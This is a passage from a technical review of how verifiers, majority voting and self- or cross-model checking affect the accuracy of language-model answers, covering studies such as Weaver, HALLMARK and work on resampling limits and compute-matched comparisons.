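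Song and colleagues used two kinds of cut-off. A global cut-off accepts every answer above a given score, so it may keep all the answers to one problem and none to another. A quantile cut-off keeps the same share of the answers to each problem, such as the top fifth, so it needs several answers to each problem and keeps some even if all of them are wrong.

The choice of cut-off can turn a gain into a loss. Keeping the top fifth of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model's GSM8K answers produced the 5.6-point loss mentioned earlier, while keeping the top 30% produced a loss of 2.0 points. With the same answers and scores, a global cut-off of 0.7 produced a gain of 2.4 points, and a cut-off of 0.8 produced a loss of 1.1. For the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, raising the global cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 changed a gain of 3.8 points to a loss of 6.6.

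Song and colleagues state that they report results at the optimal cut-offs. Choosing the best of several results on the same data inflates the reported gain on average, because the highest result is usually due in part to luck. Suppose a verifier's true gain is 2 points at each of five cut-offs, and the measurements have independent errors with a standard error of 1 point each. The highest of the five measurements will average about 3.2 points. In practice, measurements at neighbouring cut-offs use many of the same answers, so their errors tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the highest would average 2.5 points.

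The bias in their study is probably modest. The same cut-off was best for most models under each verification method, which left less room to fit it to one model's lucky result, and the full tables also show less favourable cut-offs. Still, a selected cut-off shows how well a verifier could do after tuning. Someone who picked a cut-off of 0.8 in advance would have found that the 14-billion-parameter model made its answers worse. The usual remedy is to choose the cut-off on one set of problems and report the gain on another. Song and colleagues suggest tuning on a small model and applying the result to a larger one, but warn against expecting a cut-off to transfer between tasks.

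### The ceiling on resampling

If a system stops at the first answer its verifier accepts, false positives limit its accuracy no matter how many attempts it makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple Python problems. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and much larger test sets from extended versions of the benchmarks served as the grader. One program meant to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

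These false positives made up a larger share of the passing programs from weaker models. Several of these models were less accurate after unlimited resampling than GPT-4o was on a single attempt. The formula for precision partly explains the larger share of false positives. Even if the tests pass the same fraction of every model's wrong programs, a weaker model writes more wrong programs for each right one, so a larger share of its passing programs are wrong.

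Stroebl and colleagues also describe the process with a simple model, using numbers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on HumanEval. It treats 58% of the problems as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the other 42% as hard, with a success rate of 13%, so the generator's average accuracy is 55.9%. All correct programs and a quarter of incorrect ones pass the tests. With unlimited attempts, the accepted program is correct on 96.4% of easy problems and 37.4% of hard ones, which limits overall accuracy to 71.6%. Pooling all accepted programs gives a precision of 83.5%, which would imply a gain of 27.6 points over the generator's average, but resampling can add at most 15.7.

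Each attempt at a given problem has the same chance of success, but later attempts are riskier overall because most easy problems leave the process when their first program passes. With the same numbers, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should give up after two programs are rejected, even if further attempts cost nothing.

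Stroebl and colleagues varied how much harm a false positive does. When a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. When the harm was high enough, the best number was zero. False positives accumulated at very different rates across models, and the researchers could not explain why.

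These models are old, and current ones solve such problems far more reliably. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, and it applies to any generator and any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers, as long as the system stops at the first accepted answer. A system can do better by ranking its candidates with a finer score, or by writing more tests to separate those that passed. A sound proof checker has no false positives, so it imposes no such ceiling, provided the formal statement matches the intended problem.

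### When one kind of answer is rare

Precision drops most when a verifier has to detect something rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on detecting false references in scientific papers, including citations of papers that do not exist. A "positive" here is a reference the model flags as false, rather than an answer it accepts as right, but the same formula applies.

Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 90.6% of the false references in the benchmark and 15.4% of the genuine ones. More than half the benchmark's references were false, but Kim and colleagues estimate that the share in real submissions is nearer 2%, though they note that published audits give only a rough estimate. At that rate, 200 of every 10,000 references would be false, and the model would flag 181 of them along with 1,509 of the 9,800 genuine ones. Only 10.7% of its flags would be correct, so a reviewer would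 have to check more than nine flagged references, on average, to find a false one. If 30% of the references were false, 71.6% of the flags would be correct.

If 2% of references were false, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have a precision of 16.3%, higher than that of Opus 4.7, even though it caught only 47.6% of the false references. It flagged 5.0% of the genuine ones, so its ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate was higher. The model with the higher ratio is more precise at any base rate, although precision varies enormously with the base rate. Which model a conference should use also depends on how many false references it is willing to miss.

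A verifier's recall and false alarm rate may change. Kim and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 through the same service in May and September 2026, with the same prompt and settings. The share of genuine references it wrongly flagged, its false alarm rate, rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and the share of false ones it caught rose from 75.2% to 90.6%. If 2% of the references were false, precision would have fallen from 17.6% to 10.7%. They attribute the change to the service behind the model's name. Rewording the prompt also changed the false alarm rates of the four models they tested, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

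When a verifier checks a generator's answers, either the right answers or the wrong ones can be rare. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 98% of the time, the verifier rejects seven right answers for every wrong one. If the generator solves a very hard problem only 2% of the time, right answers are as rare as false references, and only 5.8% of the answers the verifier accepts are right. To reach 90% precision on that problem, a verifier would have to accept right answers at 441 times the rate it accepts wrong ones. If it accepted 90% of right answers, it could accept only about 0.2% of wrong ones.

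Small experiments cannot confirm a false positive rate that low. If a verifier accepts none of 100 wrong answers, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would leave precision at 38% on the same problem. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 wrong answers, with none of them accepted. Those answers have to come from the generator being tested, since a weaker generator's errors may be much easier to catch.

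## Majority voting as the baseline to beat

Precision measures how far to trust an answer by itself. A system that has sampled several answers can also count how many agree, which takes almost no extra compute. A verifier can therefore improve on a single attempt and still do worse than a simple majority vote.

### Why agreement is evidence

When a problem has only one correct answer, all correct solutions reach it, while wrong solutions often reach different answers. Suppose a generator gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Majority voting over five samples, which picks the most frequent answer and breaks ties at random, is right 59.6% of the time. With enough samples, it would almost always be right.

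A verifier might accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Picking at random among the answers it accepts, or among all five if it accepts none, gives an accuracy of 53.1%, which is 13.1 points better than one attempt but 6.5 points worse than the vote. Holding the vote only among the accepted answers, however, raises accuracy to 61.6%, two points above the plain vote, if the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to how common an answer is.

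The distance between a single attempt and the oracle therefore has three parts:

$$\text{pass@}K-\text{pass@}1=(\text{vote}-\text{pass@}1)+(\text{verifier}-\text{vote})+(\text{pass@}K-\text{verifier})$$

The selection gain is the sum of the first two parts. Only the second shows whether the verifier is better than majority voting, and it can be negative.

In papers that treat the vote itself as the verifier, as Shafayat and colleagues do, the second part is zero by definition. But their training experiments show how informative agreement can be. On two of three training sets, rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer initially raised its accuracy on other competition problems about as much as rewards from an answer key did. On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, before the collapse into identical answers described earlier. After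 such a collapse, agreement is no longer evidence that an answer is correct, because the answers no longer come from real attempts at the problem.

Voting also needs answers that a script can match exactly. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that voting is therefore hard to use for code, software agents and open-ended tasks, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. Such tasks may have no majority-vote baseline, and in that case the natural figure to report is the gain over a single attempt.

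### The same check by a weak model and a strong one

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a checker could improve on a vote among four samples. The generators were three small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. All three attempted GSM8K problems, and two also attempted MATH-500 and the mathematics questions in JEEBench, which come from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the problems were originals and half were versions with one condition changed.

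If all four samples agree, the system returns their answer without a check. Otherwise, the checker receives one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts. It must quote the facts each solution relies on, state whether the solution uses them correctly, and label it sound or flawed. If one solution is labeled sound, the system returns its answer. If several are, it returns the one with the most votes among them, and if none are, it returns the majority answer.

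Agrawal and colleagues ran this prompt and rule twice, once with each generator checking its own samples and once with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI, checking them. They also had gpt-oss-120b judge the same candidates without the prescribed form.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 85.1% | 51.6% | 20.5% |
| Vote among four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
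| Generator checks itself | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, same prompt and rule | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, judging freely | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Oracle (pass@4) | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

On MATH-500, self-checking scored 2.5 points higher than a single attempt but 2.3 points lower than majority voting, so a paper that gave only the first comparison would report a success. On GSM8K, self-checking erased the entire benefit of voting because it corrected 18 wrong majority answers but replaced 57 right ones with wrong ones. The 2.2-point loss on JEEBench could be due to chance.

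With gpt-oss-120b as the checker, the same procedure beat majority voting by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points. Accuracy was higher still when the checker judged freely, without the form, especially on hard problems. On JEEBench, gpt-oss-120b judged none of the solutions sound in 612 of the 694 cases where the samples disagreed, so the system fell back on the majority vote.

On MATH-500, the fair comparison between the two checkers is 54.1% against 62.3%, because the 66.0% also reflects the freer format. Agrawal and colleagues did not let the generators judge freely. Their closest test used an older method, Universal Self-Consistency, in which the generator sees all four of its samples, including duplicates, and picks the most consistent one. It scored 89.3%, 56.8% and 22.0% on the three benchmarks, not significantly different from majority voting on any of them. Some of the loss from self-checking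 may therefore come from the stricter format or the hidden vote counts rather than the generator's judgement.

The changed problems could favour gpt-oss-120b, because Agrawal and colleagues kept only those it had solved. But on the original problems, its free judgements still beat majority voting by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points.

### How much evidence it takes to overturn a vote

Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference between the checkers with a calculation. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that an answer with $v$ of the four votes is right. On a development set of GSM8K problems, $p(v)$ was 9.7% for one vote, 51.1% for two and 77.8% for three. The odds, $\rho(v)=p(v)/(1-p(v))$, are therefore 0.107, 1.045 and 3.505.

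The strength of a "sound" verdict is its likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\Pr(\text{sound}\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{sound}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

This is the verifier's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, the same $t/f$ that determines precision. By Bayes' rule, the verdict multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $\Lambda$. A challenger with $v_c$ votes then overtakes a majority answer with $v_m$ votes if

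$$\rho(v_c)\,\Lambda>\rho(v_m),\quad\text{or}\quad\Lambda>\frac{\rho(v_m)}{\rho(v_c)}$$

The bar is 32.4 for a 3–1 split (about 32.6 if calculated from the rounded odds), 9.7 for a single-vote answer in a 2–1–1 split, and 1 for a tie.

The generators fell far short of the first two thresholds. When checking their own GSM8K answers, they judged 57.0% of the correct ones sound, but also 36.5% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio was 1.3 on MATH-500 and barely above 1 on JEEBench. If a generator also judged the majority answer flawed, the GSM8K ratio rose to 2.3 at most. Evidence this weak cannot justify overturning a 3–1 or 2–1–1 vote on GSM8K under any decision rule. The ratios for gpt-oss-120b were 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench.

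The test is stricter than it needs to be, however. It raises the challenger's odds but leaves the majority answer's odds unchanged, although two different answers cannot both be right. Evidence for one is also evidence against the other. If a wrong challenger is equally likely to pass whether or not the majority answer is right, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{challenger right}\mid\text{sound})}{\Pr(\text{majority right}\mid\text{sound})}=\Lambda\,\frac{p(v_c)}{p(v_m)}$$

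The bar is then $p(v_m)/p(v_c)$, which is 8.0 for a 3–1 split and 5.3 for 2–1–1. Self-checking fails to meet these lower bars too, so the conclusion still holds.

The lower bars may also explain why gpt-oss-120b did well in cases where, by the original test, it should not have overturned the majority. The original bar for a 3–1 split, calculated from the MATH-500 answers, was 27.9, well above the checker's ratio of 11.8. Yet it overturned five 3–1 majorities there, each time replacing a wrong answer with a right one. On GSM8K, where the ratio was also just short of the recalculated bar, it overturned 14 such majorities, correcting ten wrong answers and replacing two right ones with wrong ones.

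The ratio needed to overturn a majority vote depends on how reliable agreement is on the given problems. On JEEBench, the original formula requires a ratio of only 3.6 for a 3–1 vote, because the generators often agreed on a wrong answer. Even when all four samples matched, the answer was wrong 46.2% of the time, compared with 2% on GSM8K.

### Two missing controls

Nearly half of the corrections came from ties. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-120b corrected 61 wrong majority answers when it followed the form, and in 27 of these cases the votes had split 2–2 or four ways. On MATH-500, 27 of 59 corrections came from ties. Majority voting has no basis for choosing among tied answers, and drawing more samples would break many ties without any checker.

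The right control is therefore a vote among eight samples, which takes about as much compute as four samples and the most expensive check. Agrawal and colleagues did not run it, but they argue that it would not close the gap, since the fourth sample added only 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points on the three benchmarks. Those small gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because an even-numbered sample often only creates a tie. On MATH-500 the second sample added 0.2 points, the third 3.1 and the fourth 1.4, so a fifth could add more than the fourth did. Still, four more votes would have to add 9.6 points to match free judging on MATH-500, which seems unlikely. Eight samples would also use more tokens than free judging, which used only 21% to 69% more than the four samples alone.

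The paper also does not compare these scores with gpt-oss-120b solving the originals alone. The model had already solved all the changed problems once. If it could do so again, it would need to solve only about a third of the MATH-500 originals to beat the 66.0% it achieved by judging. Someone able to run gpt-oss-120b might have no reason to sample from the small models. The experiment shows that a strong model can choose well among a weaker model's answers, but not that checking is easier than solving for either model.

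### Weaver against the vote

Weaver, the system that Saad-Falcon and colleagues built to reduce the shortfall from the oracle, has the largest margin over voting of these methods. It combines 33 reward models and judges, and it works out how far to trust each of them mostly from how often they agree with one another. It first converts every score into a yes or no. If two verifiers make independent mistakes, the probability that both accept an answer is

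$$\pi\,t_i t_j+(1-\pi)\,f_i f_j$$

where $\pi$ is the share of answers that are right and $t$ and $f$ are each verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Answer keys for 1% of the data provide an estimate of $\pi$. Each pair of verifiers then gives equations for the unknown rates, and Weaver finds the rates that fit all the pairs best. Independence is a strong assumption, since models trained on similar data tend to share blind spots. Saad-Falcon and colleagues themselves blame correlated biases on hard problems for the shrinking benefit of each added verifier.

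The table shows results for 100 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The two MMLU sets test general academic knowledge.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Self-checking | 78.1% | 43.1% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| Vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
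| Oracle (pass@100) | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

Self-checking made almost no difference and lost to the vote on all four sets, much as it did with small models. Adding verifiers was not enough either, since a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models scored 69.1% across the four sets, below the vote's 72.2%. Weaver averaged 87.7%, or 15.5 points above the vote. (Other passages of the paper give margins from 12.3 to 16.0 points, partly because its tables give different scores for the vote on GPQA Diamond.) Weaver also beat the vote by 12.8 points with an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger than that, so its advantage does not depend on verifiers much larger than the generator.

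Weaver's advantage takes a lot of compute, because dozens of models have to read every answer. To reduce it, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a verifier with only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. This verifier adds 0.57% to the compute needed to generate the answers, and it still beat majority voting on GPQA Diamond by about 23 points. But they trained it on 80% of the benchmark's questions and tested it on the remaining 40 or so, which came from the same source. It may do much worse on other kinds of questions.

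### Questions on which voting backfires

Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and extra samples then make the failure more certain. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, using 64 samples per question. Voting was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and on 65.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

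These results are compatible because a question that the model usually gets wrong has little accuracy to lose. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time on 60 questions, where a particular wrong answer is more common, and 55% of the time on 40 others. A single attempt is right 34% of the time on average. With many samples, the vote fails on all 60 questions in the first group and succeeds on all 40 in the second, so voting raises overall accuracy to 40% even though it lowers accuracy on most questions.

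Knowing when to trust the vote would help. Choosing the best number of votes for each question in hindsight would raise accuracy over a single attempt by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. Part of this gain is luck, because the same samples are used both to choose the number of votes and to compute the score. Bahuguna estimates the achievable improvement at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

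Agreement among samples was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when its samples agreed less. A rule that stopped after eight samples if at least three-quarters agreed, and otherwise used all 64, used about a third fewer samples but did not improve accuracy. Llama was barely better than chance on these four-option questions, so the Qwen results are more informative. Both models are small and old, and Bahuguna could not complete the experiment with newer reasoning models. GPQA's wrong options are also deliberately plausible, which makes samples more likely to agree on the same mistake.

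### Comparing at equal compute

A vote and a verifier that start from the same number of answers do not cost the same. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, count the cost of $S$ solutions with $V$ written checks each as

$$C=S(1+\lambda V)$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a check relative to a solution. In their main experiment, $\lambda$ was 2 and $V$ was 32, so each solution with its checks cost as much as 65 solutions without any. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated the solutions, and a version of it that they had trained on GPT-4o's written checks served as the verifier. For a given number of solutions the verifier beat the vote, and it matched the vote's accuracy with a quarter as many. For a given amount of compute, the vote won until budgets became large. The table shows how much more compute verification needed, first to match the vote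 and then to reach the stated improvement over it.

| Generator and problems | Compute to match the vote | Improvement over the vote | Compute to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | nearly double | 256 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

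The improvements are small, and so are the test sets. On the 128 MATH problems, a 3.8% improvement is about five problems. On GPQA Diamond, verification with the 70-billion-parameter Llama used 256 times the compute for a 2.5% improvement, which is fewer than two of the 64 questions. The pattern of voting first and verifying later is better supported than any single number, since it recurred with every model and dataset.

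Voting does better at small compute budgets because each sample takes little compute. It stops improving once it converges on the answer the model gives most often, which happened at around 128 solutions on MATH. Verification can continue to improve after that. Singhi and colleagues found that the best use of a growing compute budget $C$ is to increase the number of solutions as $C^{0.57}$ and the number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$. Ten times the compute would then go to about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

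In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) sampled far more solutions than the number at which majority voting levels off. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked each up to 50 times, rewriting it as a formal proof before looking for errors. When the best candidates had similar scores but different answers, the model compared them directly. In another version, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did the checking. The table gives the number of problems solved.

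| Method | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| 200 votes | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| 1,000 votes | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 solutions, Pro checks | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| 200 solutions, Flash checks | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |

Taking five times as many votes barely changed the results, while Pro solved more problems on every benchmark by checking its own solutions. On one AIME problem, for example, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one was right, but the checker scored the right one at 98% and none of the 124 above 36%. The full procedure could take 130 million tokens per problem, about $650 at the prices of the time. Without the direct comparisons, it solved 457 of the MATH problems, three fewer than majority voting.

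Zhao and colleagues estimate that the version with Flash as the checker uses about as much compute as 500 votes, which allows a rough comparison at equal compute. Even against 1,000 votes, it solved four more AIME problems and 11 more reasoning problems, but four fewer on MATH and one fewer on LiveBench Math. Each method was run only once, and there were only 15 AIME problems, but the results suggest that verification can be worth its compute on some hard problems and not on easier ones. Singhi and colleagues likewise found the largest relative improvements on the hardest MATH problems.

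The compute needed for verification varies with the procedure. Agrawal and colleagues' procedure skips verification when the answers are unanimous and otherwise checks all the candidates in one call, so it needs a small fraction of the compute that 32 checks per solution would take. However, it worked only when the checker was stronger than the generator.

### Whether a score only repeats the vote

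A verifier can score well without using any information that a vote would miss. The generator in the earlier example is right 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If the same model checks each candidate by solving the problem again from scratch and accepting the candidate when the answers match, it accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its precision is therefore 72.7%, so filtering gains 32.7 points. This gain comes only from drawing more samples and looking for agreement, so the fair baseline is a vote that also counts the solutions produced during checking.

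Scores can also look informative because they separate easy questions from hard ones. Bahuguna measured how many times more probable the chosen option letter was than the next most probable one. Across all questions, this ratio exceeded about 22,000 to 1 for 82.0% of Qwen's right answers and 76.2% of its wrong ones, but Bahuguna detected no difference between right and wrong answers to the same question. A more direct test of whether a score only repeats the vote is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question that received the same number of votes. If the verifier scores the right ones higher, its score adds information beyond the vote.

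Some scores do seem to add information beyond agreement between samples. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared agreement with the confidence models state alongside their answers to trivia questions. Stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones in both model families tested, and agreement was a poor substitute because separate samples often repeated the same error. But averaging the two did not work reliably in both families.

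*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) gives a rule for combining a judge's score with the vote, as part of a method for training models that handle images and text. If $s$ is a judge's score for an answer and $f$ is the answer's share of the votes, a rarer answer $a$ outranks a more common answer $b$ when

$$s(a)-s(b)>w\log\frac{f(b)}{f(a)}$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the votes count. If the difference in scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, this is the corrected test for overturning a vote, with $(f(b)/f(a))^w$ in place of the measured $p(v_m)/p(v_c)$. A weight of 1 treats an answer with three votes as three times as likely to be right as an answer with one. In the GSM8K data of Agrawal and colleagues, the answer with three votes was eight times as likely to be right, which corresponds to a weight of about 1.9. For Bahuguna's Llama model, whose answers were no more reliable when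 its samples agreed, the best weight would be much lower.

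## Using the same model or a different one as verifier

In an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, having small models check their own answers gave no improvement over a vote, but having gpt-oss-120b check them did. This switch changed both the model used as verifier and its mathematical ability. Papers use the same name for gaps measured with the same model as verifier and with a different one, although the two are different quantities.

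### What each pairing measures

In self-verification, the same model generates and judges the answers, so any gain comes from information the model already had. But the misconception that caused a wrong answer can also lead the model to accept it. For example, a model that treats 50 minutes as half an hour will calculate that Weng, who babysits for $12 an hour, earned $6, and will then accept $6 as correct.

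In cross-verification, a different model judges the answers. It may not share the misconception, but it may also be better at the problems, in which case it can solve each one again and compare results. The generator in the voting example is right 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. When it checked its own answers by solving each problem again, precision was 72.7%, a gain of 32.7 points. A stronger model could check the answers in the same way. If it is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the six wrong answers, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 1.7% of the wrong ones, so precision is 97.3% and the gain is 57.3 points. The gain is 24.6 points larger, even though neither model examined a solution and each check took as much work as solving the problem.

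To control for this, an experimenter can score the verifier as a solver on the same problems. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time by itself, a user who can run it has little reason to start from the weaker model's answers. The 97.3% is higher than 90% only because agreement between two models is further evidence, so comparing the gain with the verifier's own accuracy is not quite enough. The experimenter can also apply the matching rule to the verifier's own solutions, accepting a candidate whenever the two answers agree. If the verifier's real verdicts are no better than the rule's, there is no evidence from the experiment that reading the candidate helped.

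*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models as both generators and verifiers. Each model wrote solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, human annotators marked each step, and the model then judged the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The two shares would have been equal if the models had accepted every step, so they must have either caught more wrong steps than they rejected right ones or rejected nearly everything on problems where most steps were wrong. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong steps would show which happened.

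### Gains by generator and verifier size

Song and colleagues varied the generator and the verifier separately. The table gives the gains from filtering, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K. The verifiers scored answers by the probability of the word "Correct", and a quantile cut-off on these scores determined which answers were kept.

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
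|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7 billion | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72 billion | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

With the other model held fixed, the gain generally grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator. The two smallest verifiers lowered the accuracy of the largest generator. When the verifiers instead wrote out a rating from 1 to 10, the smallest one still lowered the largest generator's accuracy by 3.1 points, but the 1.5-billion-parameter one raised it by 0.7.

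The self-verification gains, on the diagonal, are 3.4, 5.3, 4.7 and 2.4 points. Moving down the diagonal improves both the verifier, which raises the gain, and the generator, which lowers it. Pairing each model only with itself therefore can't show whether larger models are better at checking, though in this grid they clearly are.

One possible sign of shared blind spots is that the 7-billion-parameter model gained less from its own verdicts than from those of either smaller model. But the differences are only 0.2 and 0.6 points, and its own verdicts were better when they were given as written ratings.

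The grid can't show how much the largest verifier relied on solving the problems itself. The verifier couldn't write out a solution, because this method reads off a probability without any written reasoning. It still added 24.9 points to the smallest generator, compared with 21.6 when it wrote a justification and a rating. A large gain evidently didn't require writing out a fresh solution. However, the two methods used different kinds of cut-off, and a large model may recognise a familiar result without working it out.

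### Self, same-family and cross-family checks

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* makes the broadest comparison of solver-verifier pairings, mostly using its 21 post-trained models. Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers, slightly larger when the verifier was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. A family is a series such as Qwen3, with the base and post-trained versions counted as separate families. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves.

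Better solvers accepted more wrong answers (false positives) when they or other models in their family had written them, but slightly fewer when the answers came from other families.

However, the averages behind these results do not separate the effect of model family from the effect of the generator's ability. When a strong model checks answers from other families, the generator is often weaker than itself and makes more errors and more obvious ones. A strong verifier would therefore show larger gains across families even if family made no difference. A fairer test would match the generators' accuracy, or give every verifier the same wrong answers. The family labels are also imperfect, because the four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained further on the output of DeepSeek's R1. Pairing one of them with Qwen2.5 counts as cross-family even though both are Qwen models.

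The study partly avoids relying on the labels by measuring how similar two models' solutions are. It converted each solution from 12 small post-trained models into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the solution's meaning, and averaged the similarity of each pair of models' embeddings over all problems. The models formed 24 pairs within families and 108 across them. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Gains across families fell as similarity rose, while gains within families were too small to show a clear trend. Measuring similarity by the probability that the verifier assigned to the generator's text gave the same pattern.

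This supports choosing a verifier that works differently from the generator, but the evidence is correlational. Models of equal strength may write alike, so dissimilar pairs will often combine a strong verifier with a weak generator.

The study also compared Qwen models before and after reasoning post-training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Average accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, the post-trained models rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they gained less from self-verification. Both families got better at verifying answers from other model families, and Qwen3 improved more.

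Self-verification gains less after training partly because the model is more accurate, which leaves fewer errors to remove. The higher false positive rate is better evidence that the model's checking has changed, although the remaining errors may be harder to detect. Having the versions from before and after training judge the same wrong answers would distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether stronger models gain more from self-checking

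Song and colleagues found that the relative gain from self-verification grows with pretraining compute. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found almost no such gain for the strongest reasoning models, though the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The two studies use different measures. The later study reports absolute gains, which also showed no clear trend in Song and colleagues' data.

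The studies also used different models. Song and colleagues used base models to keep the effects of post-training out of their results, and the later study found larger self-verification gains in the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families than in Qwen3 and DeepSeek. So pretraining may increase the relative gain while reasoning post-training reduces the absolute gain. The reduction from post-training is the effect that needs explaining.

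*When Does Verification Pay Off?* proposes that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a separate check finds little more. To test this, the researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait", "reconsider" and "mistake". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The difference is striking, but the search only detects words such as "wait", which may not signal a correction. A single match was enough, and longer solutions have more chances to contain one. The comparison is also between two newer model families and two older ones, so any other difference between them could explain the result equally well. One candidate is how varied their solutions are. Reinforcement learning can bring pass@1 and pass@k closer together, as it did in Zhou's experiment, leaving less for any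 verifier to gain.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) labelled the individual steps of solutions to four sets of mathematics problems. Steps in which a reasoning model checked, criticised or reconsidered its work often made up about a third or more of the total. The share was highest on MATH500, which is easier than the AIME sets, so models do not seem to check more on the problems they are likely to get wrong. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of these reflections confirm the answer the model has already reached. The reflections took up a lot of text and improved accuracy only marginally.

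If checks during solving rarely correct anything, they can't have removed most of the errors that a separate check would otherwise catch, so the proposed explanation is doubtful in its simplest form. A better explanation may be that a reasoning model tends to confirm its own answer whether it checks during the solution or afterwards, because the same misconception affects both checks. *First Try Matters* found that including reflections in training data helped, so practice in checking may improve a model's first answer rather than help the model correct it later.

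A direct test would record both the first answer that appears in a solution and the final one. Suppose first answers are right 60% of the time, final answers are right 75% of the time, and a separate self-check raises accuracy to 76%. Checking would have added 16 points in total, but the published gap would include only the last one. If first answers were already right 74% of the time, the small gap would need another explanation.

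The example also shows that the experimenter chooses where generation ends and verification begins. A reasoning model's pass@1 already includes any checking it does before it commits to an answer, so its gap measures the benefit of an additional check, whereas the gap for a model that answers directly measures the benefit of the first check. We can therefore learn little about which model verifies better from comparing their gaps, unless the experimenter also reports how much text each generator could write and how accurate its first answers were.

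### Accepting one's own errors

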